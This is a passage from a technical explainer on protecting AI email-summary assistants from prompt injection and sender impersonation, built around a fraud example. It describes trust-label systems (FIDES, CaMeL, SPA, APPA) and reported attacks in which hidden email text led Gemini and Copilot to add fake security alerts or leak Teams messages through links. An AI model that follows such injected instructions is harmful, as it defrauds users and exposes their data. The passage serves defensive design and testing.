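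The model still chooses what to cite. It writes each citation in a standard format, and software converts this into a position and the text at that position. In May 2026, the documentation described citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". Anthropic also states that the feature won't return citations to documents or locations that the developer didn't supply. So code guarantees that the cited passage exists and contains the quoted words, which rules out quotations that are invented or credited to the wrong message. It doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the sentence, so the versions that passed the quotation check could pass here too.

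Anthropic advises developers who extract separate fields from a document to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the API guarantees neither. Code that produces a digest should likewise check each sentence for a citation, and mark or drop any sentence without one.

Requesting summaries as JSON can interfere with citations. In May 2026, the API returned an error if a request combined citations with structured outputs, the setting that forces a reply to fit a JSON schema. According to later documentation, a prompt asking for only JSON may produce few or no citations, and the recommended alternative is to ask for one line per field and parse the lines in code. An application that already collects its summaries as JSON would need to change its prompt and parser.

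The model also receives a document's title and optional context field, although it can't cite either. Developers who want to keep display names from the model should leave them out of both fields. Code can use the document number in each citation to find the source record.

Anthropic's *Search results* describes a related feature that fits email better. The developer labels each item with any stable identifier, and every citation returns that identifier with the text of the cited blocks. A digest program could use the message's handle as the identifier and put each sentence in its own block, because the model can cite only whole blocks. The program could supply Tom's note and the text he forwarded as separate items, so that each citation leads to the right source record.

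Positions don't mean the same thing in every provider's output. Google's *GroundingSupport interface* links a segment of the model's response to the chunks of retrieved content that support it. The start and end positions mark the segment within the response, not the evidence within the source. Code that treated them as positions in an email would print unrelated words as evidence. It should use the chunk numbers instead, and either print the whole chunk or find the relevant passage in it some other way.

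## Combining trust levels across sources and limiting what they can trigger

Suppose Priya's assistant can make payments as well as write digests. Before it pays an invoice, code has to determine how trustworthy everything that led to the payment is, which usually means checking several messages. The source records contain a separate trust level for each message, so the code needs one rule for combining the levels and another for what the combined level allows.

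### One level for several messages

Northfield's scale puts mail from authenticated colleagues at "high", mail from authenticated outsiders in its registers at "medium" and all other mail at "low". Written as a formula, the lowest-source rule is:

level(output) = min(level(source 1), level(source 2), …, level(source n))

For messages A and B together, this gives:

min(high, low) = low

Adding message C keeps the trust level low, since min(high, low, low) is low. A summary combining message A with an authenticated invoice from a registered supplier would have medium trust.

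The sources include everything the model received, so Priya's own request and the developer's instructions need trust levels too. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) covers both in the scale used by ARM, a program that checks each tool call (a request by the model to run a function, such as sending an email) before the call runs. From most to least trusted, the levels are the developer's instructions, the user's input, output from trusted tools, output from untrusted tools, and the descriptions that come with tools. Descriptions come last because whoever runs a tool's server can rewrite them to mislead the model.

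Code can keep the combined level as a single running value. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that this value can only stay the same or fall as an agent reads more. On Northfield's scale, it can fall at most twice. Once the assistant has read message B, ten more messages from Dana won't raise it.

Under the second rule, each tool has a minimum trust level, and code runs a call to that tool only if everything that went into the call meets that level.

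### Where the rule comes from

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace both rules to Denning's lattice model of 1976 and Biba's integrity model of 1977. In Denning's model, every piece of data has a security class, and data can flow only where the order of the classes permits. A lattice is an ordering in which any two classes have a defined combination, even if neither outranks the other. If Northfield had separate levels for suppliers and auditors, with neither above the other, text drawn from both would get the highest level that is no more trusted than either. If all levels are ranked, as with high, medium and low, the combined level is the minimum of the two.

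Biba's model applies the idea to trust. Data of low integrity must not influence an action that requires higher integrity, so a flow is allowed only if:

level required by the destination ≤ level of the source

Secrecy works in the opposite direction, because secret data must not flow to a less protected place. Mixing sources therefore makes text less trusted and more secret. If only the finance team may read one message and only the purchasing team may read another, a summary of both should go only to people on both teams.

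Code can track which inputs each result depends on in an ordinary program, but any token in a language model's prompt may affect any token in its output, and the output doesn't show which ones did. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) therefore gives every model response the combined label of everything the model read. A label in this research consists of a trust level and usually a list of permitted readers.

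Citations are not a safe substitute for this. In PromptArmor's test of Slack AI, the citation left out the attacker's post, so a trust level based on the citation would have been too high.

Summarising text doesn't raise its trust level. If it did, a fraudster could make an email trusted by having a model rewrite it.

Costa and colleagues mention a less strict method by Siddiqui and others. It identifies the messages that influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response has fewer sources, so it may receive a higher trust level. The method requires more computation, and a hostile message might still affect which messages the first step selects.

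### Stopping B's account number

Priya tells the assistant, "Pay Acme's invoice." The payment tool takes a supplier, an amount and an account number, and Northfield requires the account number to have a high trust level. Message B supplies the fraudster's account number. It needs no hidden instruction because, as Girrens and Wang point out, an agent can follow exactly the steps the user intended and still send the money to an account an attacker chose.

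FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches labels to each message in the agent's conversation, each field that a tool returns and each stored variable. In an ordinary agent, the planner (the model that chooses which tools to call) would read the emails itself, and its whole conversation would drop to low. FIDES hides them instead. When a tool returns a field with a lower level than the conversation, code stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, or to a second model that can read the contents but has no tools. In outline, on Northfield's scale:

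```
read_emails(number=3)
    -> #read_emails_0 (low)
query_llm("Extract the amount and account", #read_emails_0)
    -> #query_llm_0 (low)
pay("Acme", #query_llm_0.amount, #query_llm_0.account)
    -> refused: the account number must be high
```

Just before each call, code replaces the variables with their contents and checks the labels. The account number inherited the emails' low trust level, so code refuses the payment. If the planner opened the variable and read the emails, its conversation would become low-trust, and code would refuse the payment for that reason. FIDES also lets a developer set a different requirement for each argument, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message while allowing its text to come from any source.

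However, a developer has to choose to check the arguments. Costa and colleagues say the policies they tested did not. Those policies checked whether untrusted text had influenced the planner's choice of tool, and B's account number could have passed that check inside a variable.

CaMeL, from Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), records more about each value. According to Girrens and Wang, one model turns the user's request into a program, and a second model, without tools, interprets the untrusted text. The first model never sees the values the program produces. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy that checks this record. Northfield could write a policy that accepts account numbers only from its supplier register. The payment tool would then reject B's number because it came from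 an email.

For payments, a rule about origin is better than a trust level. A high level shows that a message is authentic, but not that its request is authorised. In the attack that Barracuda staged, the request to change the bank details came from the chief executive's real account, so it would have had a high trust level. A tool that required only a high level would have made the payment, while one that required an account number from the supplier register would have refused. However, Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's protection is only as good as its policies, which someone has to write correctly for every tool.

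Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, checks the whole plan before any of it runs. The planner writes a complete list of steps without seeing any emails, using a small language with six kinds of step. Code then works out a trust level for each result and rejects the plan if any tool would receive data below its minimum level. Decisions also have levels, so if the plan pays Acme only when an email calls the invoice urgent, the payment inherits that email's level, even if the account number is trusted. A rejected plan ends the request, because a planner that could try again could use the reasons for each rejection to adjust an unsafe plan until it passed.

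### A level that lasts until Tuesday

An assistant with memory can read something one day and act on it later. Girrens and Wang give an example very close to Priya's. On Monday a user asks an agent to find an Acme invoice and keep the details, which include an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user says, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday".

SPA saves each result in three separate parts: the value, its label, and a description for the planner. On Tuesday the planner receives only the description and writes a step to retrieve the value. That step restores the label from Monday, so the account number is still labeled low-trust and code rejects the payment.

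Many agents instead have a model condense what happened into short notes. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this can make untrusted text look more authoritative. The rewriting may remove the suspicious wording and the mention of the source but keep the part that later triggers an action. Message B could become the note "Acme has a new account", followed by the number. On Tuesday, that note would look no different from something Priya had said herself. The paper proposes that the platform keep each memory's source, trust level and rewriting history, so that none of these depends on the wording.

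*MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry, so the label persists across sessions. The paper presents this as an addition to FIDES, which tracks labels while an agent plans. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes a simpler scheme with only two labels. A session becomes tainted when the agent reads outside content, such as email, or retrieves a tainted memory. Everything the agent saves in that session from then on is permanently labeled tainted. Once a session has retrieved a tainted memory, code blocks the tools that send data out.

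The simpler scheme is easy to build, but it treats every email as tainted, so an assistant that read only Dana's message couldn't save anything as trusted. With source records, code could base the label on the checked sender instead.

### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues measured the drawbacks with AgentDojo, as did Girrens and Wang. The benchmark simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack, and has 97 user tasks, such as making a reservation or a bank transfer. It hides attackers' goals in the material that the agent reads, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

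| System and test | Successful attacks, without and with checks | User tasks completed, without and with checks |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, AgentDojo | 152 and 0 | 84.3% and 50.0% |
| SPA, AgentDojo | 0.4% and 0.0% | 53.0% and 29.0% |
| SPA, multi-query AgentDojo | 0.3% and 0.2% | 62.5% and 35.3% |

In the FIDES row, "without checks" means an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, and the percentages are unweighted averages of the four environments. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues examined them by hand and concluded that none was a real success. The SPA rows compare SPA with and without label checks, using GPT-5.4-nano. Girrens and Wang built the multi-query test, which splits each task into two to five requests so that later requests depend on saved results. These rows can't be used to rank the two systems, because their models and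 policies differ.

Hiding text in variables recovered some of the lost usefulness. An ordinary agent with label checks but no hiding completed 41.9% of tasks, about eight points fewer than FIDES. With OpenAI's o1, which handled the variables better, FIDES's advantage grew to 16 points. A current model would probably do even better, but some of the loss is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent.

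On AgentDojo, SPA's label checks appear to add too little security to justify the loss in completed tasks. They eliminated four successful attacks out of 949 and reduced task completion by 24 percentage points. Even without the checks, SPA's planner never reads the emails, so an injected instruction has little chance of changing the plan. Kravchenko and colleagues also left AgentDojo out of their own tests because, they said, the strongest current models resist its attacks without any defence.

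A low score on an old set of attacks isn't evidence of safety, though. Edelman and colleagues' role-spoofing attacks still worked on recent models, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their test barely covers attacks stored in memory for later. The case for label checks is that they work the same way whatever the attacker writes, and a benchmark of familiar attacks can't measure that.

SPA's label check rejected about 53% of AgentDojo runs, typically because a plan passed outside data to a tool that required more trust. Much office work requires this. Paying Acme's invoice, for example, means using something Acme sent, so a strict rule blocks the genuine message C along with the fraudulent message B.

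Products have been slow to adopt these systems. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked the user to approve individual actions, and none offered trust labels. Wang, Li and Tian attribute this to the burden on users, who would have to think about where data came from in unfamiliar terms. That objection is weaker for email, because code can set the trust levels from source records and Priya never has to assign one. Developers also have less to build now that Microsoft's Agent Framework documents FIDES's mechanisms.

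### Over-marking

The lowest-source rule has a more basic problem in a large inbox. Suppose that 5% of messages are low, and that each message's level is independent of the others. The probability that a digest of 20 messages contains at least one low message is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

About 64% of digests would therefore get the lowest trust level, although 95% of the messages deserved a higher one. Researchers call this over-marking "label creep". The table gives the share of digests marked low for other inboxes.

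| Messages that are low | 5 in the digest | 20 in the digest | 50 in the digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The last row may be the most realistic for Northfield, where "low" includes every stranger. Clustering would make the shares smaller, but Priya would still see "low" almost every morning, so a single marker on the whole digest would be nearly useless.

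When an agent can take actions, over-marking also lets outsiders interfere. Anyone who can email Priya can lower the trust level of whatever the assistant reads next and so block payments she wants to make.

Better system design reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents working through thousands of tasks, without using a language model. Some tool calls introduced a label, each agent kept every label it encountered, and the researchers measured the share of calls that ended up labelled. The labels marked secrets, but they spread by the same kind of rule as labels that mark untrusted data.

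Labels spread to more calls when everything went through one central agent. When 4 of a task's 20 calls introduced a label, this design marked about five percentage points more calls than one in which agents passed results directly to whichever agent needed them. Using more agents reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. No arrangement stopped it, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels.

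An assistant that reads the whole inbox in one running conversation resembles the central agent. Making a separate model call for each message avoids the problem for digests, because code never has to combine trust levels. Each line of the digest keeps the level of its own message, high for Dana's and low for B's.

### Levels for fields

Actions usually need only part of a message, so code can also assign a trust level to each field. Chinaei's example is a contact record in which the name is trusted but an outsider supplied the email address. ARM would let an agent use the name but block it from sending mail to the address. If the whole record had one level, code would have to block both or allow both. Field levels help only if someone has set them sensibly, as Chinaei acknowledges, and they add nothing if every field inherits the record's level.

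For email, the source record already helps assign trust levels. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses with DMARC, so an agent could trust the address field even when it can't trust the body. In their tests, however, they marked a field as untrusted everywhere if any AgentDojo attack used it. A mail program with source records could be less strict and give the text of message A a high trust level because it came from Dana's account. Quoted passages, such as the copy of message B that Tom forwarded, would still need their own trust levels.

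### Keeping text away from the planner

FIDES uses variables to keep low-trust text out of the planner's context, which protects the planner's trust level. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) does something similar with sub-agents. A sub-agent may read untrusted data, and its answer stays sealed until the main model opens it. Opening the answer lowers the main model's trust level.

APPA, built by Kravchenko and colleagues, uses temporary branches. When the assistant needs to read message B, code starts a copy of the agent with the same history and trust level. Reading the message lowers the copy's own level. The copy then returns an answer in a form the main agent set beforehand, such as yes or no, a number within a range, or a choice from a list, and code discards the copy.

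A short answer leaves little room for an injected instruction. Costa and colleagues reason that a yes or no carries only one bit of information, so a policy might let it influence an action even when it came from an untrusted email. But Kravchenko and colleagues warn that a manipulated branch can still return a false value in the permitted form, so whether to trust that value is a separate decision for whoever runs the system.

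The risk depends on the question and on what the assistant does with the answer. If a branch reports that message B contains a payment request and the assistant only shows Priya the message, a wrong answer does little harm. If the assistant pays whenever the answer is yes, a one-bit, yes-or-no answer is enough for the fraud to succeed. An account number that a branch returns from message B is the fraudster's, even if it is correctly formatted.

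### Raising a level

A company eventually has to act on what outsiders send. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the established term "endorsement" for treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. The model that read a message must not endorse it, because the message may have influenced the model.

APPA gives a blocked agent a list of ways forward that an administrator has registered in advance. If a required earlier step is missing, the agent can complete it. Sometimes the agent can do the risky reading in a branch. Registered code can also transform the data into a cleaner version with a new level. Finally, a fixed rule, a person or a second model can approve the blocked call, within limits the administrator set.

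An approval covers one exact call and leaves the trust level unchanged. If Priya approves a payment of 46,000 euros to a particular account, the assistant can't change the amount or the account, and tomorrow's payment needs its own approval. This is safer than marking message B as trusted, which would let everything else in the message through. If the approver is a second model that also reads the fraudster's text, part of the original problem returns. The administrator's limits then determine how much damage a wrong approval can do.

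Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on two sets of tasks, with three current models. It completed 64.2–91% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. On the office tasks, which they designed themselves, agents with the protections relaxed let 30–39.5% of attacks through, so the attacks did work. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of those office tasks. This fell to 56.5% without branches and 35% without the list of ways forward, but attacks still failed in both cases. Blocking alone was therefore enough to stop the attacks, while the branches and the list helped the agent complete more tasks. The 1,320 runs repeat only 44 task designs, though, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be.

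Changing a trust level permanently is harder than approving one call. ARM has no feature for it, and Chinaei describes it as an open problem. The check has to run outside the model and resist manipulation, and Chinaei suggests tying each permission to a specific value or transformation and recording its use. *PerMIT* (2026) applies a strict version of this to agent memory, where nothing can change an existing entry's label. The system displays the entry's exact text, and if the check accepts it, code saves the text as a new, trusted entry and leaves the untrusted original in place. Whether the new entry deserves its label depends entirely on that decision. A person who approves dozens of entries a day may stop reading them, so the system should rarely ask for approval.

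Northfield can avoid most of these decisions by taking account numbers from its supplier register. For an ordinary invoice, code looks up Acme's account there, and the payment tool never receives an account number from an email. Message B claims that the account has changed, so the lookup isn't enough. Someone in accounts has to call Acme on the phone number in the register, not one from the message. If Acme confirms a new account, that person enters the account number Acme gave over the phone into the register, and the one in message B keeps its low trust level.

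## Showing the marker where the model cannot write

Even if the assistant refuses to pay the account in message B, Priya can still pay it herself. Her decision depends partly on what she sees in the digest, and a correct trust marker won't help her if the summary beside it can contain a fake one.

### False alerts inside real summaries

Figueroa (2025), in *Phishing For Gemini*, describes a flaw that a researcher reported to 0DIN, which collects reports of security flaws in AI systems. The researcher hid text in an email, for example by making it white on a white background. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Google's Gemini included in its summary a warning that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised, with a phone number to call. The warning appeared only in the summary, so it seemed to come from Google. Figueroa gives no success rate.

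Google replied that it was already introducing defences and had seen no evidence of real attacks of this kind, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini for Workspace has been exploited to send emails*. A month earlier, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) had described several defences. Gemini doesn't load external images in its answers, and it replaces links it judges unsafe with the words "suspicious link removed". Neither measure would remove a phone number. Writing for Google in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

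In March 2026, the security company Permiso reported a similar weakness in Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three places where people can ask Copilot to summarise an email. Copilot refused to summarise a short email that contained an obvious instruction to it. With longer, more realistic emails, the results differed between the three places.

| Interface | Result with longer emails |
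|---|---|
| "Summarize" button in Outlook | sometimes a normal summary, sometimes one with fragments of the attacker's text |
| Copilot chat pane in Outlook | usually ignored or refused the instruction, but followed it in some mail programs |
| Copilot in Teams | usually a normal summary followed by the attacker's text |

Permiso gives no counts, so the table shows only the general pattern. In one demonstration, the attacker's text became a security alert with a link. In another, Copilot looked up recent Teams messages and put their contents into the attacker's link. Clicking the link would have sent those contents to the attacker. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) lists the flaw as an information disclosure with a severity of 7.1 out of 10.

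Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within five days of Permiso's report. It traced part of the cause to how some programs displayed text and handled links, and finished rolling out a fix on 11 March. Microsoft (2026) later added a filter to Defender, its security product, that quarantines emails when it detects prompt injection with high confidence. The filter has been on by default since early July for customers with eligible plans.

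A filter of this kind may miss an attack it doesn't recognise. An application can limit the damage by controlling how it displays the model's text, but it has to do so in every interface. A marker that existed only in Outlook would have been missing in Teams, where Permiso's attack worked best.

### A separate area for the marker

One of Outlook's own warnings had a related weakness that didn't involve AI. When an email arrives from an unfamiliar address, Outlook shows a notice beginning "You don't often get email from". Certitude's *Exploring Anti-Phishing Measures in Microsoft 365* reports that Outlook inserted this notice into the body of the message, so the sender could hide it with the styling code that sets an email's fonts and colours. Microsoft decided not to fix this immediately, according to TechRadar's *Check that email carefully*. After a later change, Certitude could still hide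 the words but not the grey bar behind them, although a sender could make the whole email the same grey.

A digest should therefore keep the marker and the summary in separate parts of the screen. On a web page, the code might be:

```
row.marker.textContent  = marker_text(source_record)
row.summary.textContent = clean(model_text)
```

The first line uses only the source record, and the second is the only one that displays the model's text. Setting `textContent` makes the browser show the string as plain characters, so formatting code in it has no effect. The summary also needs a box of limited size so that long text can't cover the marker or push it off the screen.

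The `clean` function removes anything that could make plain text look like part of the application. This includes invisible characters, characters that reverse the reading direction, and the ticks and warning triangles the application uses in its own markers. It also turns line breaks into spaces, because a false marker is more convincing on its own line.

Code must also remove the model's images, because an image's address can contain stolen data, and loading the image sends that data to the attacker without a click. It replaces the model's links with a single link that uses the identifier in the source record to open the original message. If Priya needs a link from the email, she can find it in that message.

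The marker may contain text the sender wrote. If it quotes message B's display name, code must clean that name in the same way, limit its length and put it after the domain. Domains can mislead too. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) points out that a mail program may cut off part of the sender's address. The owner of `mail-relay.example` can send mail from `northfield.example.mail-relay.example`, and if a narrow screen cuts off the end, Priya sees only Northfield's domain. Code should cut the beginning instead, or let the domain run onto a second line.

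Every item needs a marker, including those that don't look suspicious. If the application marked only suspicious messages, an item with a missing source record would look the same as one that had passed every check. The marker for an item with a missing source record should read "Sender not checked".

These rules can't stop a model from writing a false alert in plain words. If message B produced one, Priya would see a warning about her password under a marker naming mail-relay.example. The marker would give her a reason to doubt the warning, but she might still call the number in it. Figueroa recommends searching summaries for phone numbers, links and urgent security language, then flagging or removing them. The application should also keep its own security alerts out of the summary box, so that any apparent alert there is false.

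### Wording for A, B and C

The marker's wording should report what the check established, without suggesting that a message is safe or fraudulent.

| Message | Misleading marker | Better marker |
|---|---|---|
| A | Verified: Dana Ortiz | Sent from Dana Ortiz's account at northfield.example |
| B | Verified sender | Sent from mail-relay.example, outside your organisation. Uses the name of your colleague Dana Ortiz. |
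| C | Failed security check: possible fraud | Says it is from acme.example. We couldn't confirm this. |

Priya would probably take "verified" on message B to mean that Dana had sent it or that the payment was genuine. The better marker shows the domain and leaves out the authentication pass, which would only reassure her.

The words "outside your organisation" aren't enough by themselves, because they also apply to every honest supplier. *Phishing Codebook* (2024) criticises warning banners that don't explain what is suspicious about an email. The second sentence of B's marker gives that explanation. Code can write it because the source record contains the conflict over Dana's name.

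The marker for message C shouldn't call the invoice fraudulent or safe. An explanation that mailing lists often cause failed checks is better placed behind a link, together with advice to confirm payment details by phone. If the marker included this explanation, it would also appear on a forged invoice and give the reader an excuse to ignore the marker.

The marker for message A names Dana's account, not Dana herself, and a green tick would lose that distinction.

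### What readers do with sender information

Accurate wording helps only if people read and understand it. *FakeBehalf* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a line that some mail programs display when one person or service sends an email on another's behalf. The programs usually take this line from the Sender header, which the sender can forge. Fifty university students played an assistant who handles a group leader's email, in what the researchers described as an anti-phishing game. Each judged five emails. The last was the same fraudulent message for everyone, shown with one of four randomly assigned versions of the line.

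| Sender line on the fraudulent email | Students who judged it genuine |
|---|---|
| An address at the recipient's own organisation | 9 of 18 |
| An address at another organisation | 3 of 10 |
| An address at the attacker's domain | 1 of 14 |
| No line | 1 of 8 |

The paper's abstract states that half of the 50 participants were susceptible to the deceptive line, but this figure comes from only the 18 who saw their own organisation's domain. A false line seems to have made the fraud more convincing. It is less clear that a true line helped, since 1 of 14 is hardly different from 1 of 8 in groups this small. The students also knew they were looking for phishing, so they were probably more careful than Priya would be on a busy morning.

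Ma and colleagues found that 13 of 20 mail programs displayed the Sender header in this way. A trust marker should never use that header as evidence, because the header could then have the same effect as the forged line in the experiment.

Three of the other four emails were legitimate, but the students mistook them for phishing in 27 of 150 cases (18%). If people reject that much genuine mail, a marker that labels message C as possible fraud could easily stop Priya from paying a real invoice.

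*Presenting Suspicious Details in User-Facing E-mail Headers Does Not Improve Phishing Detection* (Zheng and Becker, 2022) tested whether people do better when nothing distracts them from the sender's details. Participants saw only the header details that a mail program normally displays. Even then, fewer than 30% of a representative sample detected most of the phishing emails. The researchers concluded that people don't recognise the tricks that impersonators use.

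*Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024) found that looking at the sender made people less likely to fall for phishing. However, participants who judged four phishing emails reported 78 times that they trusted one because the sender seemed known or trustworthy. For one of the emails, many said they didn't check the address because they had seen the sender's name before, a habit that Message B also relies on.

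These results are a good reason for the marker to show an explanation of the problem, not just the address. Priya shouldn't have to notice that mail-relay.example and northfield.example are different and then remember where Dana works. Code has already compared the two domains, so the marker can show the result.

Warnings can change what people do. In *Oh, sh*t! I actually opened the document!* (2024), a study of people reading email in virtual-reality headsets, about 75% of participants who saw a warning said they wouldn't interact with the email, compared with 20% of those who saw none. The emails with warnings may have looked more suspicious anyway, which could explain some of the gap. Participants said that spam warnings did little to help them judge whether an email was safe, but everyone who saw a more specific warning, such as "likely phishing", used it in deciding what to do.

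The researchers had also sent participants a legitimate email that they knew mail providers would flag as phishing. A warning can therefore put people off a genuine message as well as a fraudulent one. An application should save its most disruptive warnings for conflicts like the one in message B. *Phishing Codebook* cites a study by Petelka and colleagues in which warnings that forced people to pay attention worked best. For B, the application could show only the marker until the user clicks, then display the summary.

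All four studies tested ordinary emails, and readers may treat summaries differently. Permiso argues that people trust Copilot's summary panel more than the email behind it. That is plausible, but Permiso didn't measure it.

### Labelling text or withholding it

Some systems withhold text instead of labelling it. SPA, which checks an agent's plan before running it, treats the screen as a destination with its own display policy. If an item violates the policy, code replaces it with a redaction marker and shows the rest. With tools, one violation stops the whole plan, but Girrens and Wang are less strict about the screen because displaying text has no outside effect by itself.

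SPA's policy covers both secrecy and trust, but the case for withholding is much stronger for secrecy. If Priya isn't allowed to read a confidential message, labelling its summary doesn't solve the problem. Withholding low-trust text, however, has a serious drawback. Messages B and C both have low trust levels, so hiding every low-trust summary would also hide the genuine invoice and first enquiries from new customers. Priya would then have to open the originals, where message B displays Dana's name and address and there may be no trust marker.

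Withholding a summary stops an attacker from using it to reach the reader. According to Google's help page on malicious content, Google sometimes excludes only the malicious part of the material from Gemini's response and sometimes gives no response. Giving no response lets one hostile email block a whole digest. If the application instead withholds one item at a time, the attacker can hide only the summary of his own message.

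For most low-trust mail, a label is the better choice. The application can withhold a summary when the source record contains a conflict or a filter has detected prompt injection, but it should always leave the marker in place and let the reader open the summary. Message B would then appear like this:

> Sent from mail-relay.example, outside your organisation. Uses the name of your colleague Dana Ortiz.
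>
> Summary hidden. Show summary.

If Priya clicks, the summary opens in its own box below the marker. She can still believe it, but she sees an explanation of the problem first.

### Notifications, speech and exports

Not every summary appears in a window that the application controls. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an email assistant that people could talk to through a phone or smartwatch. Speech has no separate area for a marker, and neither do many notifications or a piece of copied text. Code has to put the marker into the output itself, using a reserved prefix that it removes from the model's text:

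```
text   = clean(model_text)
text   = remove_characters(text, "[]" and look-alikes)
output = "[Sent from mail-relay.example, outside your organisation] " + text
```

Here the application reserves square brackets for markers and removes them all from the summary. This is safer than deleting a phrase such as `[Sent from`, because removing every bracket can't create a new one. If the model wrote `[Se[Sent fromnt from`, deleting the phrase in the middle would join the remaining pieces into a new `[Sent from`.

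Some characters look like square brackets but have different codes. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that can see a user's screen, handles a similar problem before it redacts private information. Its code converts variant forms of a character into a standard form and maps look-alikes to the characters they resemble. A summariser should do this on a temporary copy, find the brackets there and delete the matching characters from the original text. Displaying the converted copy could garble a name by replacing Russian letters with Latin ones. No list of look-alikes is complete, so an unusual character could still get through.

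Removing the prefix doesn't remove every false claim about the source, because the model can still write "This came from Dana's account" without brackets. The real marker therefore has to come first, in the same form every time, so that readers learn where to find it.

Notifications often cut off the end of a text, which is another reason to put the marker at the start. If there isn't room for both, the notification should show only the marker, and the reader can open the application to see the summary. A notification that read "Asks you to pay Acme's 46,000 euro invoice today" would show Priya the request with no sign of who made it.

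When summaries are read aloud, listeners can't hear brackets, so if the summary of message B included the words "Next message, from Dana Ortiz's account", the rest would sound like a new item. Code can use one voice for markers and another for summaries, and remove any markup from the model's text that could switch voices. It can also announce the end of each item, as in "End of message from mail-relay.example". A listener can easily miss the first few words, so for a message with a conflict it may be safer to read only the marker and ask the listener to look at the screen.

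When Priya copies a summary, the application can add the prefix to the copied text, even if she selected only part of a sentence. It can't do this for a screenshot, and she can delete the prefix after pasting. If she pastes the summary into an email to Tom, the prefix becomes ordinary text that anyone could have typed, so Tom's assistant should treat it like other quoted text, with no authentication result of its own.

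An exported file can keep the marker and summary in separate columns, along with the message's identifier and authentication result. Code should save the summary explicitly as text, because some spreadsheet programs run a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. People can edit the file, so a program that imports it should use the identifier to look up the source record and write the marker again.

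## Testing that markers survive

Judging whether such a pipeline works requires evidence for two separate claims. The first is that every item on the screen carries the marker for its own source record. This depends only on code, so a reviewer can establish it by reading that code, and one counterexample disproves it. The second is that the summaries describe the messages correctly. Their accuracy is a rate that depends on the model, the prompt and the date of the test.

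A score of "99% correct" for a digest doesn't show whether the other 1% were clumsy summaries or wrong markers. The pipeline may be good enough to use if they were clumsy summaries, but wrong markers mean the code has a bug.

For the first claim, the reviewer checks that the function that writes the marker takes only the source record as input, then finds every place where the application displays a summary. Tests come second because they can show that errors exist but not that there are none (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026, *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*).

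### Tests on messages A, B and C

The tester first writes by hand the exact marker the application should display for each message. The marker for A names Dana's account, the marker for B names mail-relay.example and includes a note about the use of Dana's name, and the marker for C lists acme.example as unconfirmed. The table shows which marker should appear beside each message's text after each change.

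| Change | Text of A | Text of B | Text of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Swap the headers of A and B | B | A | C |
| Replace the model with a stub | A | B | C |
| Add forged authentication headers to B and C | A | B | C |
| Reverse the order of the batch | A | B | C |
| Return an unknown or repeated handle | A | B | C |
| Delete B's source record | A | "Sender not checked" | C |
| Save and reload the summaries | A | B | C |
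| Export the digest | A | B | C |

The expected result in most rows is no change, so a program that stored the three markers and never recomputed them would pass most of the tests. It would fail the header swap and deleted record tests.

In a **header swap**, the tester exchanges all the headers of A and B, including the authentication results, and leaves the bodies in place. The request to pay today should now appear under Dana's account. This is correct, though it looks alarming, because the marker describes the headers. If the markers stay with the bodies, some part of the program is deriving the sender from the text, perhaps from the name "Dana" at the end.

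The tester has to swap the message bodies in stored copies that the mail server has already checked, because resending the messages with swapped bodies would break any DKIM signature that covers the body. The program must then write new source records. If the tester swaps the bodies after the records exist, the hashes no longer match, and the program should stop with an error.

The swap is a form of metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes as it should. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that a single rule about how the output should change can test any number of inputs without anyone labelling the right answers, so a tester can swap headers between thousands of pairs of real messages. Every violation of the rule is a real fault because code compares the markers exactly.

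A **stub model**, or mock, has the same interface as the real model but returns whatever the tester chooses. Kohl and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services used one to make tests of a driver-assistance agent repeatable. Some programming kits include a stub. Version 4 of the AI SDK has one, along with a helper that delays the output.

The stub should return the kinds of text most likely to cause trouble: an empty string, a refusal, a very long text, HTML, broken JSON and an exact copy of A's marker. Property-based testing generates hundreds of random inputs, including ones nobody thought of, and checks that a stated rule holds for each. *Teralizer* (2025) shows why one input isn't enough. A test that the absolute value of 0 is 0 still passes if a fault makes the function return negative results for positive numbers.

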